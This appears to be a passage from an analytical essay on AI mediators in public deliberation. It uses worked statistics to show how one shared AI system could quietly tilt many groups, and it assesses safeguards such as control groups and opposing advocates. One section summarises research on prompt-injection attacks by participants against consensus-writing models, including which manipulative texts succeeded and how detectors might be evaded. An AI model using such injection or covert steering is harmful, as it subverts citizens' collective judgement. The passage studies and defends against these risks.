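Groups that never meet would all receive the same tilt if they used the same mediator. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the mediator moves every group's average opinion by 0.1 points, and that the groups' results otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 0.8. The average of 25 groups has a standard error of $0.8/\sqrt{25} = 0.16$, so the tilt is too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between groups. With 1,000 groups, the standard error falls to 0.025, and the tilt is four times the standard error.

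Even with 1,000 groups, the organisers could not recognise the tilt. If good arguments alone would have moved the groups by 0.4 points and the mediator added 0.1, the organisers would measure the total of 0.5 very precisely but would not know how much of it came from the mediator. To find out, they would need to compare groups with and without a mediator, using about 1,000 of each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If they gave a mediator to only fifty of the hundred groups, they would detect the tilt about one time in ten.

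If the organisers act on the average, adding groups makes the mediator's tilt more effective. If opinion would otherwise have been exactly at the midpoint of the scale, the average of 25 groups would fall on the mediator's side about 73 per cent of the time, and the average of 1,000 groups almost always would.

### Common shifts in the Habermas Machine trials

Tessler and colleagues could look for shifts in opinion shared by separate groups in the online assembly of 200 British people, because every group discussed the same nine questions. They found some evidence of a common shift on five. The share of people who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and the share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. The evidence was weaker for shifts on encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net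 zero emissions. Opinion on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 per cent, but the change was not statistically significant.

The researchers had not planned this analysis, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the two clearest shifts. Good arguments could have caused them, since people in different groups may well have written similar reasons, but so could a bias in the machine's statements. On all five questions, people moved towards agreeing with the proposal as worded. If each shift had been equally likely to go either way, all five would have gone the same way one time in sixteen. A mediator that tended to support whatever proposal it was asked about would produce this pattern, but so would five proposals with good arguments behind them.

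Tessler and colleagues tested for such a habit. For each group and question, they calculated the share of the machine's statements that were more favourable to the proposal than the group's middle opinion. They checked whether members moved further towards the proposal when this share was higher. The relationship was positive but not statistically significant ($p = 0.15$), and the researchers concluded that AI bias had not caused the common shifts.

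This conclusion is too strong. The test compares groups that all used the same mediator, so it can detect a tilt only if the tilt differs between groups. If every group's statements tilted towards the proposal by the same amount and moved every group's members by 0.1 points, the test would find no relationship, even though the mediator caused the whole movement. The estimate is also imprecise, and the true relationship could be about twice as strong as the one observed. The rough measure of each text's position would tend to hide a real relationship.

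Agreement did not rise in the groups that read one another's opinions without a mediator, but that does not show which way those groups would have moved on these nine questions. The trials therefore cannot separate the effect of good arguments from the effect of the mediator.

### Groups with and without a facilitator

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared group discussions with and without an AI facilitator. In its larger study, 675 people worked in groups of three. In each round, members divided a budget of real donations among three charities, talked by text for five minutes and divided it again. Each group had three rounds in random order, one with no facilitator and one with each of two AI facilitators. One facilitator mainly summarised the discussion, and the other intervened when it detected problems such as premature agreement.

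The researchers did not intend to favour any charity, but across this study and a smaller one, the facilitators shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points, about a sixth of what each charity would receive from an equal three-way split. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement within groups, so measuring agreement alone would have missed their influence. Participants also reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitators shifted the money.

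The analysis of individual charities was exploratory. With nine charities and several facilitators to compare, the largest difference would probably look sizeable even if it were partly due to chance. The groups also had an unusual reason to accept suggestions, because those that agreed more had more influence on the final donations. With only five minutes to talk, they may have settled on whichever charity the facilitator had made prominent. People with a year to reflect would have more time to notice this and object.

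The earlier experiment by Li and colleagues is more reassuring, since preparing with a chatbot did not change how far or in which direction people's views had moved by the end. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that the changes people made straight after using the chatbot could reflect either careful thought or steering. People also used the chatbot only before the discussion, and it wrote nothing on the group's behalf.

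Designers can bias a system's writing through its instructions, without changing the underlying model. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examines contextual claims about abortion written by Grok, xAI's model, and traces a pro-life bias in them to one of the guidelines Grok was following. Without that guideline, the bias was no longer statistically significant. Mediating between members of a group is a different task from writing such claims, but a mediator also follows instructions, and they are the same for every group that uses it.

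We know of no published experiment in which researchers deliberately biased an AI mediator, though one may exist. The closest evidence comes from the biased writing assistants described earlier, which shifted users' opinions despite warnings. A mediator's text might have less influence than theirs because several people with different views examine it, or more because it is presented as the group's own position.

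### How a mediator weighs and interprets views

The Habermas Machine had one measurable lean, toward minorities. Its revised statements gave them a weight of 0.36, more than their 0.29 share of members. Tessler and colleagues think this happened because the first statement appealed to the majority and so drew critiques from the minority, which the machine then used in its revision.

Suppose a group's minority rates a proposal 6 on a seven-point scale and its majority rates it 2. A statement that weighted everyone equally would score about 3.2, and one that gave the minority a weight of 0.36 would score about 3.4. If the same side were in the minority in most of the hundred groups, most of their statements would lean towards that side. But in the trials, opinions moved somewhat towards majorities even as the statements moved towards minorities, so readers do not simply adopt a statement's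 lean.

Many people would welcome extra weight for minorities, but others would see it as a departure from political equality. Other systems may give minorities less weight. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue for using AI to support public deliberation but warn that language models' summaries often underrepresent minority views. Two mediators could therefore describe the same hundred groups differently, and each mediator's account would look consistent across all of them.

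Models might also fail to integrate views that really conflict. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) draws on 1,980 runs in which groups of five AI agents answered surveys, in most cases before and after discussing a topic from a real citizens' assembly. The agents' discussions scored about as well as human ones on qualities such as respect and giving reasons. But their scores on the deliberative reason index, which compares people's reasons with their policy preferences, rose by only 0.03 even with detailed instructions, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies. The agents did best on practical questions, such as what to do about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. On some ethically contested topics, including a Swedish city's policy on begging, their scores fell.

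The agents' starting views were also only about a third as varied as people's. Even groups that mixed models from different companies had only about half the human variety. In a small pilot, Flechtner gave the agents value profiles taken from real participants. This made their starting views more varied than people's, but it did not make their reasoning more consistent. The agents tended to adjust their considerations while keeping their policy preferences, whereas people in the assemblies changed their preferences more.

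This is indirect evidence about mediators, because a mediator reads people's opinions and does not have to supply its own. But it suggests that a mediator faced with two conflicting positions could go wrong by writing a fluent text that sounds like a resolution without working out how each side's reasons bear on the other's. Flechtner argues that the Habermas Machine's results cannot show whether participants reasoned their way to common ground or the machine found wording that enough of them could accept. Flechtner does not claim that the results are wrong, and suggests using the deliberative reason index to tell these two explanations apart.

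If the wording of statements can sway groups, whoever controls the wording has a good deal of power. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that research on adding language models to Polis raised the concern that the power to interpret people's views could become too concentrated. A model's account of what thousands of people meant is much harder to check than a Polis vote count, which anyone can verify. If every group uses the same model, they all depend on its interpretation.

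### Manipulation by participants

An outsider may not need to control the mediator to steer a group, because participants' text can alter what the mediator writes. Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, tested this on three small general-purpose models, using real opinions on 62 policy questions from the Habermas Machine trials. They replaced one opinion in each set with text written to manipulate the model, then checked whether the consensus statement's position changed between agreement, disagreement and no clear side.

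All three models were vulnerable to manipulation, especially when opinion was evenly divided. Commands to the model and claims that agreement was impossible tended to work better than emotional appeals or invented statistics. Some of the changes in evenly divided groups would have happened even with an honest mediator. If two people support a policy and two oppose it, replacing one opponent with a supporter makes the split three to one, and a fair summary should change. The model more clearly failed when the manipulation overturned a solid majority.

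Gudiño and colleagues then tried several defences together. A detection model caught 99.3 per cent of the manipulative texts without flagging any genuine opinions. Another model reduced each remaining opinion to a position and a list of reasons. They also trained the statement writer further, rewarding it for following the balance of opinion, and this training produced most of the improvement. With all the defences in place, attacks against a clear majority no longer changed the outcome in the tests where they had done the most damage.

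The defences worked poorly in evenly divided groups, where the system often reported a clear verdict that the members had not reached. They also caused errors when there was no attack. They usually changed the system's reading in fewer than 20 per cent of these cases, but in more than half for some groups that leaned moderately against a policy. Gudiño and colleagues warn that attackers who know which detector is in use may write text that evades it.

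These tests left out the Habermas Machine's simulated election and the members' own votes, so they do not show that the whole process would fail. But a persuader would not need a collaborator in each of the hundred groups to manipulate them this way. If members across the groups used the same AI adviser to help write their opinions, a corrupted adviser could put similar manipulative text into every group.

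### Whether the members' vote is enough

Defenders of AI mediation can argue that participants keep control. Tessler and colleagues describe the machine's statements as proposals that people can criticise, revise and reject. In surveys after the trials, participants mostly felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Also, 96 per cent of the machine's statements fell within the range of the members' own opinions.

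These controls would probably stop a crude attack. If the machine wrote that a group of convinced opponents supported protection, they would vote the statement down. But a slightly slanted statement can stay within the group's range of opinions and win the vote, and members who reject one statement receive another from the same writer. Members' feeling of influence is also weak evidence that they have it. In Parisi and colleagues' study, participants said that AI facilitators made the discussion more inclusive, but measures of who took part did not improve.

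The designers say it is hard to ensure that the machine's errors do not subtly bias its statements. They also leave open who should train and run such a system and how to keep it secure.

Human mediators are biased too, and possibly more than the machine. Outside judges thought the machine's statements were less likely than the human mediators' to express the writer's own opinion. A machine could therefore be the fairer choice for a single group.

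The comparison changes when there are many groups. Suppose a hundred human mediators each tilt their group's opinion, in different directions, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Their tilts largely cancel, so the average across all the groups will typically be off by about 0.05. A machine that tilts every group by 0.1 in the same direction is much fairer within most groups, but it shifts the average by 0.1. Human tilts would cancel less well if the mediators had the same training or came from the same social circles. Even then, a persuader trying to tilt most of the groups through their mediators would have to win over dozens of people, any of whom might report the attempt.

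## Ways to keep groups independent, and what they cost

Organisers who want AI help without giving one system so much reach can control when people hear from it and which groups do. Researchers have tried some of these arrangements on questions about values, and others only on questions with known answers.

### Recording a judgement before hearing the AI

If a person writes down an answer before consulting an AI system, the consultation cannot have influenced that answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure based on this idea, the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie, also without AI help.

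The usual practice is to show people the AI's answer and let them decide. Berger and colleagues compared this practice with the tree, using more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. They reconstructed the tree by pairing people who had judged the same cases without help, rather than running it live. The tree was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall, but it needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

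The tree did better because people who received the AI's advice mostly kept to their own answers. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they switched only 34 per cent of the time, whereas the second person in the tree sided with it 71 per cent of the time. Keeping to their own answers helped them when the AI disagreed and was wrong, and they rejected its answer 80 per cent of the time. The second person in the tree rejected it only 47 per cent of the time, because people judging alone often made the same mistakes as the AI.

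The AI was right in 77 per cent of cases, so the tree gained more than it lost. If the gain and loss per case stayed the same, the tree's advantage would disappear once the AI's accuracy fell to about 53 per cent. An attacker who controlled the AI could push its accuracy well below that.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that shows why. If each person is right with probability $p$, the AI is right with probability $a$, and all of them err independently, the tree is right with probability

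$$pa + p^2(1-a) + p(1-p)a.$$

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the other two, they disagree and the second person chooses correctly. If an attacker makes the AI wrong every time, only $p^2$ remains, so both people have to be right. Suppose people are right 70 per cent of the time and an honest AI 80 per cent, and people respond to contrary advice as they did in the ten datasets. The percentages of right answers would then be:

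| Procedure | Honest AI | Corrupted AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 70 | 70 |
| One person with AI advice | 75 | 56 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 83 | 49 |
| Majority of three people | 78 | 78 |
| AI alone | 80 | 0 |

The tree is the best procedure here if the AI is honest, but does worse than a single unaided person if the AI is corrupted. On six real datasets, it beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 points and needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgements. The AI alone was even more accurate on those datasets, although in the table's example an honest AI is less accurate alone than as part of the tree. Organisers who fear an attack would do better to give the AI no vote.

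They can still record each group's answer before and after the advice. Suppose 45 of the 100 groups favour protecting digital minds before they consult their advisers, and 90 favour it at the end of the year. At least 45 of those 90 changed their answer after the advice began, which the final count alone would not reveal. Li and colleagues recorded opinions at several stages of their experiment on policy questions, so they could see that their chatbot had changed the point at which people reconsidered. Such a record can't show whether the advice was good, and writing an answer down may make people slower to accept a sound correction.

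### Keeping groups apart until they have answered

Organisers can also keep groups from influencing one another by collecting every group's answer before any group sees the others'. Wang (2026), in *Recursive Organization Improvement*, simulated such influence with AI agents. One agent proposed an answer and three others reviewed it, each of them right 90 per cent of the time when judging privately. When the reviewers never copied the proposer, all four agreed on 69 per cent of questions and the majority was wrong on 3.5 per cent. When each reviewer copied the proposer 80 per cent of the time, those figures rose to 91 and 9.6 per cent.

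An organiser who treated disagreement as failure would have preferred the second arrangement, although its error rate was nearly three times as high. Separation usually makes disagreement more visible, and Sasahara and colleagues calculated that an honest panel should produce some visible dissent. Organisers would need to explain this to the public before the results were known, because a later explanation could sound like an excuse.

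Wang also shows that agents can agree for different reasons and leave the same public record. Suppose two agents are each right 90 per cent of the time. They might share a source of error that makes them right or wrong together on 80 per cent of questions. Or they might share no source of error, but the second copies the first 80 per cent of the time. Either way, both are wrong on 8.2 per cent of questions. If the second agent has to answer before seeing the first one's answer, that figure drops to 1 per cent if the second was copying, but stays the same if they share a source of error.

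Organisers could run the same test on people by showing earlier answers to only half the groups, chosen at random. If the groups that didn't see them agreed less, copying would explain part of the agreement. If they agreed just as much, the cause would have to be something else the groups share, such as an adviser, or the strength of the reasons.

Wang assumed the copying rates, so the simulation cannot show how often people copy. The crowd experiment in Buenos Aires showed the benefits of separate conversations among real people, but only on factual questions. In deliberative polls, small groups discuss political questions separately, but all the groups hear the same experts, so the polls only partly test separation.

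Isolation keeps out good arguments as well as bad ones. Suppose there is a decisive objection to the majority's view of digital minds, and each of forty isolated groups has a 5 per cent chance of discovering it during the year. The chance that at least one group finds it is 87 per cent, but on average 38 of the groups will answer without knowing about it.

The groups can recover much of this loss by answering, exchanging reasons, and then answering again. The organisers would keep both sets of answers, because the first is better evidence of what the groups concluded separately and the second draws on everything that any of them discovered. A persuasive mistake could also spread during the exchange, but the organisers could use large changes between the two sets to identify which arguments to examine. This method keeps the benefit of limited communication in Zollman's models, where someone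 keeps working on an unpopular view, and adds the benefit of having careful readers check one another's reasons.

### Assigning mediators at random

Groups that never meet can still share an AI mediator. If organisers have several mediators, they can assign groups to them at random. A large difference between the results of one mediator's groups and another's is then evidence that the mediators influenced those results.

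Parisi and colleagues compared AI facilitators within the same groups, on a question about values, how to divide money among charities. In the smaller of their two studies, each of 68 groups worked with three facilitators in random order, based on models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Comparing a group with itself removes the differences between groups, so measuring a facilitator's influence takes far fewer groups. But the method worked because each round involved different charities. A group that has discussed digital minds with one facilitator for a year cannot forget the discussion and start again with another.

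Using several mediators also limits how much any one of them can move the overall result. Consider an illustration with invented numbers. Forty groups rate the moral importance of digital minds, and the organisers average their ratings. The mediators' influence on a group's rating has a variance of 0.2, and the groups' ratings vary for other reasons with a variance of 0.8. If $k$ mediators each serve the same number of groups, and the correlation between any two mediators' influences is $r$, the variance of the average is

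$$0.2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right) + \frac{0.8}{40}.$$

The second term is only 0.02, because the differences between forty groups largely cancel. The first term depends on how many mediators there are and how alike they are:

| Arrangement | Variance of the average | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One mediator for all forty groups | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Four unrelated mediators | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Four mediators with a correlation of 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.43 |

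Four unrelated mediators remove about two thirds of the variance. If the mediators have a correlation of 0.77, as the forecasting errors of three companies' models did, four of them remove only about a sixth. Forty mediators with that correlation, one for each group, would still leave a variance of about 0.175.

The borrowed figure is probably too high, because part of that correlation came from comparing all the models' forecasts with the same outcomes. With a correlation of 0.39, the average among Kohli's nine AI judges, four mediators would reduce the variance to 0.13. Nobody has measured the correlation between mediators' influences on moral questions.

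These figures also assume that the mediators' influences average zero across all the mediators the organisers could have used. If every available mediator leaned half a point in the same direction, the expected squared error would rise by 0.25, however many mediators there were. That increase is larger than the variance in any row of the table.

### Keeping some groups without AI

Randomly assigning groups to AI mediators can measure only the differences between the mediators. Let $\theta$ be the average rating that groups would reach without AI, $b$ the slant that all the mediators share, and $m_j$ the further influence of mediator $j$. Leaving chance variation aside, groups with the first mediator average $\theta + b + m_1$ and groups with the second average $\theta + b + m_2$, so the difference is $m_1 - m_2$. However precisely organisers measure this difference, they learn nothing about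 $b$. Groups without AI average $\theta$, so groups with mediator $j$ differ from them by $b + m_j$, which includes the shared slant.

In the larger study by Parisi and colleagues, the charity Global Fund for Women received 3.8 percentage points less with the facilitator that mainly summarised than with no facilitator, and 5.5 points less with the one that intervened when it detected problems. Comparing just the two facilitators would have shown a gap of 1.7 points and missed the larger shift they shared. Both ran on the same Google model, so the example shows how such a comparison can miss a shared slant, but not how often different companies' models have one.

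Comparing groups with and without AI requires many groups of each kind. If the organisers of the forty groups gave twenty an AI mediator and twenty none, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 0.28 points, giving them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 points. But mediators with a correlation of 0.77 would typically share an influence of only about 0.4 points, and the organisers would have about a 28 per cent chance of detecting a shift of that size. They would need about eighty groups of each kind to raise that chance to 80 per cent.

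The members of these groups may also be less well informed. Berger and colleagues' results imply that, on the factual tasks in the ten datasets, people without AI advice were right about 3 percentage points less often than people with it. In Li and colleagues' policy experiment, people who reflected alone in writing took slightly more extreme positions (by about a seventh of a standard deviation) than people who had watched an unrelated video. They also reported less empathy for their opponents than people who had reflected with the chatbot, and reflecting this way did not improve the discussions that followed.

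A difference between groups with and without AI mediators could therefore come from a slant, better information or both. Suppose the mediators' sound information moves opinion 0.4 points towards protecting digital minds, and their slant moves it 0.4 points the other way. Both sets of groups would then give the same average rating, and the organisers might conclude that the mediators had no influence.

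The organisers could reduce this problem by giving the groups without AI good human moderators and time to research the question. This need not make the process worse for participants. Tessler and colleagues cite a 2023 study of Stanford's online deliberation platform by Gelauff and colleagues, in which people rated discussions with an AI facilitator about as highly as discussions with a human one on several measures. The organisers could also take the arguments that moved the other groups, have people check the facts in them, and present them to the groups without AI. If those groups were not convinced, the AI mediators' presentation may have swayed the other groups more than the arguments did. If they were, the arguments might be sound, or they might be just as misleading when a person makes them.

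It may also be hard to keep AI away from people for a year. When Schaeffer and colleagues paid people to write metaphors, they suspected that AI had written most of them. Members of a group without AI could consult a chatbot at home or hear its arguments from relatives. A persuader could also reach them through newspapers, which would make the mediators' effect on the other groups harder to detect. If the mediators moved their groups by 0.8 points and a press campaign moved the comparison groups by 0.6, the organisers would see a difference of only 0.2 and would probably decide that the mediators were harmless.

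### Requiring the strongest opposing case

Even a clean comparison cannot show what is wrong with an argument, so someone also has to look for the fault. Manin (2017) argues in *Political Deliberation & the Adversarial Principle* that neither diversity nor free speech ensures that anyone will. He imagines an assembly whose members differ in background and beliefs but all fear the same danger. If someone proposes giving the police more power to reduce that danger, the members will find different reasons in favour, and few will mention the drawbacks.

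A persuader could use diversity in the same way. If the hundred groups came to fear that billions of digital minds were already suffering, religious members might justify protecting those minds by appealing to compassion, lawyers by appealing to precedent, and engineers by appealing to caution. Their agreement would look well founded because their reasons varied, even though one shared fear had caused it.

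Manin's remedy is to require an opposing case, as a court must hear both sides before it decides. In Athens in the fourth century BC, when someone proposed replacing a law, the citizens elected five people to defend the existing one. The Catholic Church appointed a devil's advocate to argue against making someone a saint. John Stuart Mill praised the Church for listening to this advocate, but Manin points out that the Church required one, so it heard objections that people might not have raised voluntarily.

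People must also take the objections seriously. Manin describes an experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same documents about its effects, and each side became more convinced of its own view. He concludes that organisers should draw particular attention to arguments against what people already believe. Organisers would know which arguments those are if the group had recorded its answer in advance.

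Manin supports his principle with history and psychological research on bias, but does not test it experimentally. He intends it for moral as well as factual disputes. Li and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Their groups had poorer discussions of policy when no member held an opposing view, but one-sided groups were much more common on some topics than on others, so the topics may explain part of the difference.

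A debate for and against a proposal also simplifies the question. Manin sees this as partly a merit, because ordinary citizens can follow a choice between two positions more easily than a comparison of many. A two-sided debate on digital minds could leave out people who want research first, or who would protect only some kinds of minds. Organisers could hold a separate debate on each proposal, but this would take longer.

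Someone must also decide what counts as the opposing case. Until 1987, the American fairness doctrine required broadcasters to present opposing views on controversial public issues. Manin reports that some stations avoided controversial subjects so nobody could accuse them of breaking the rule, and that disputes over what counted as an opposing view repeatedly went to court. The organisers of the hundred groups could face similar complaints from anyone whose objection they left out.

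A different human advocate could present the strongest opposing case to each group. These advocates would be harder to corrupt together than a single AI system, and more likely to find different faults. An AI system could write the case cheaply for every group, but a persuader who controlled it could supply both the argument and a weak reply to it. Manin would let advocates defend their own interests if they declared them and kept to the question, so an employee of an AI company could argue openly against protecting digital minds. The advocates would have to prepare without the groups' AI advisers, or they might all overlook the same objection.
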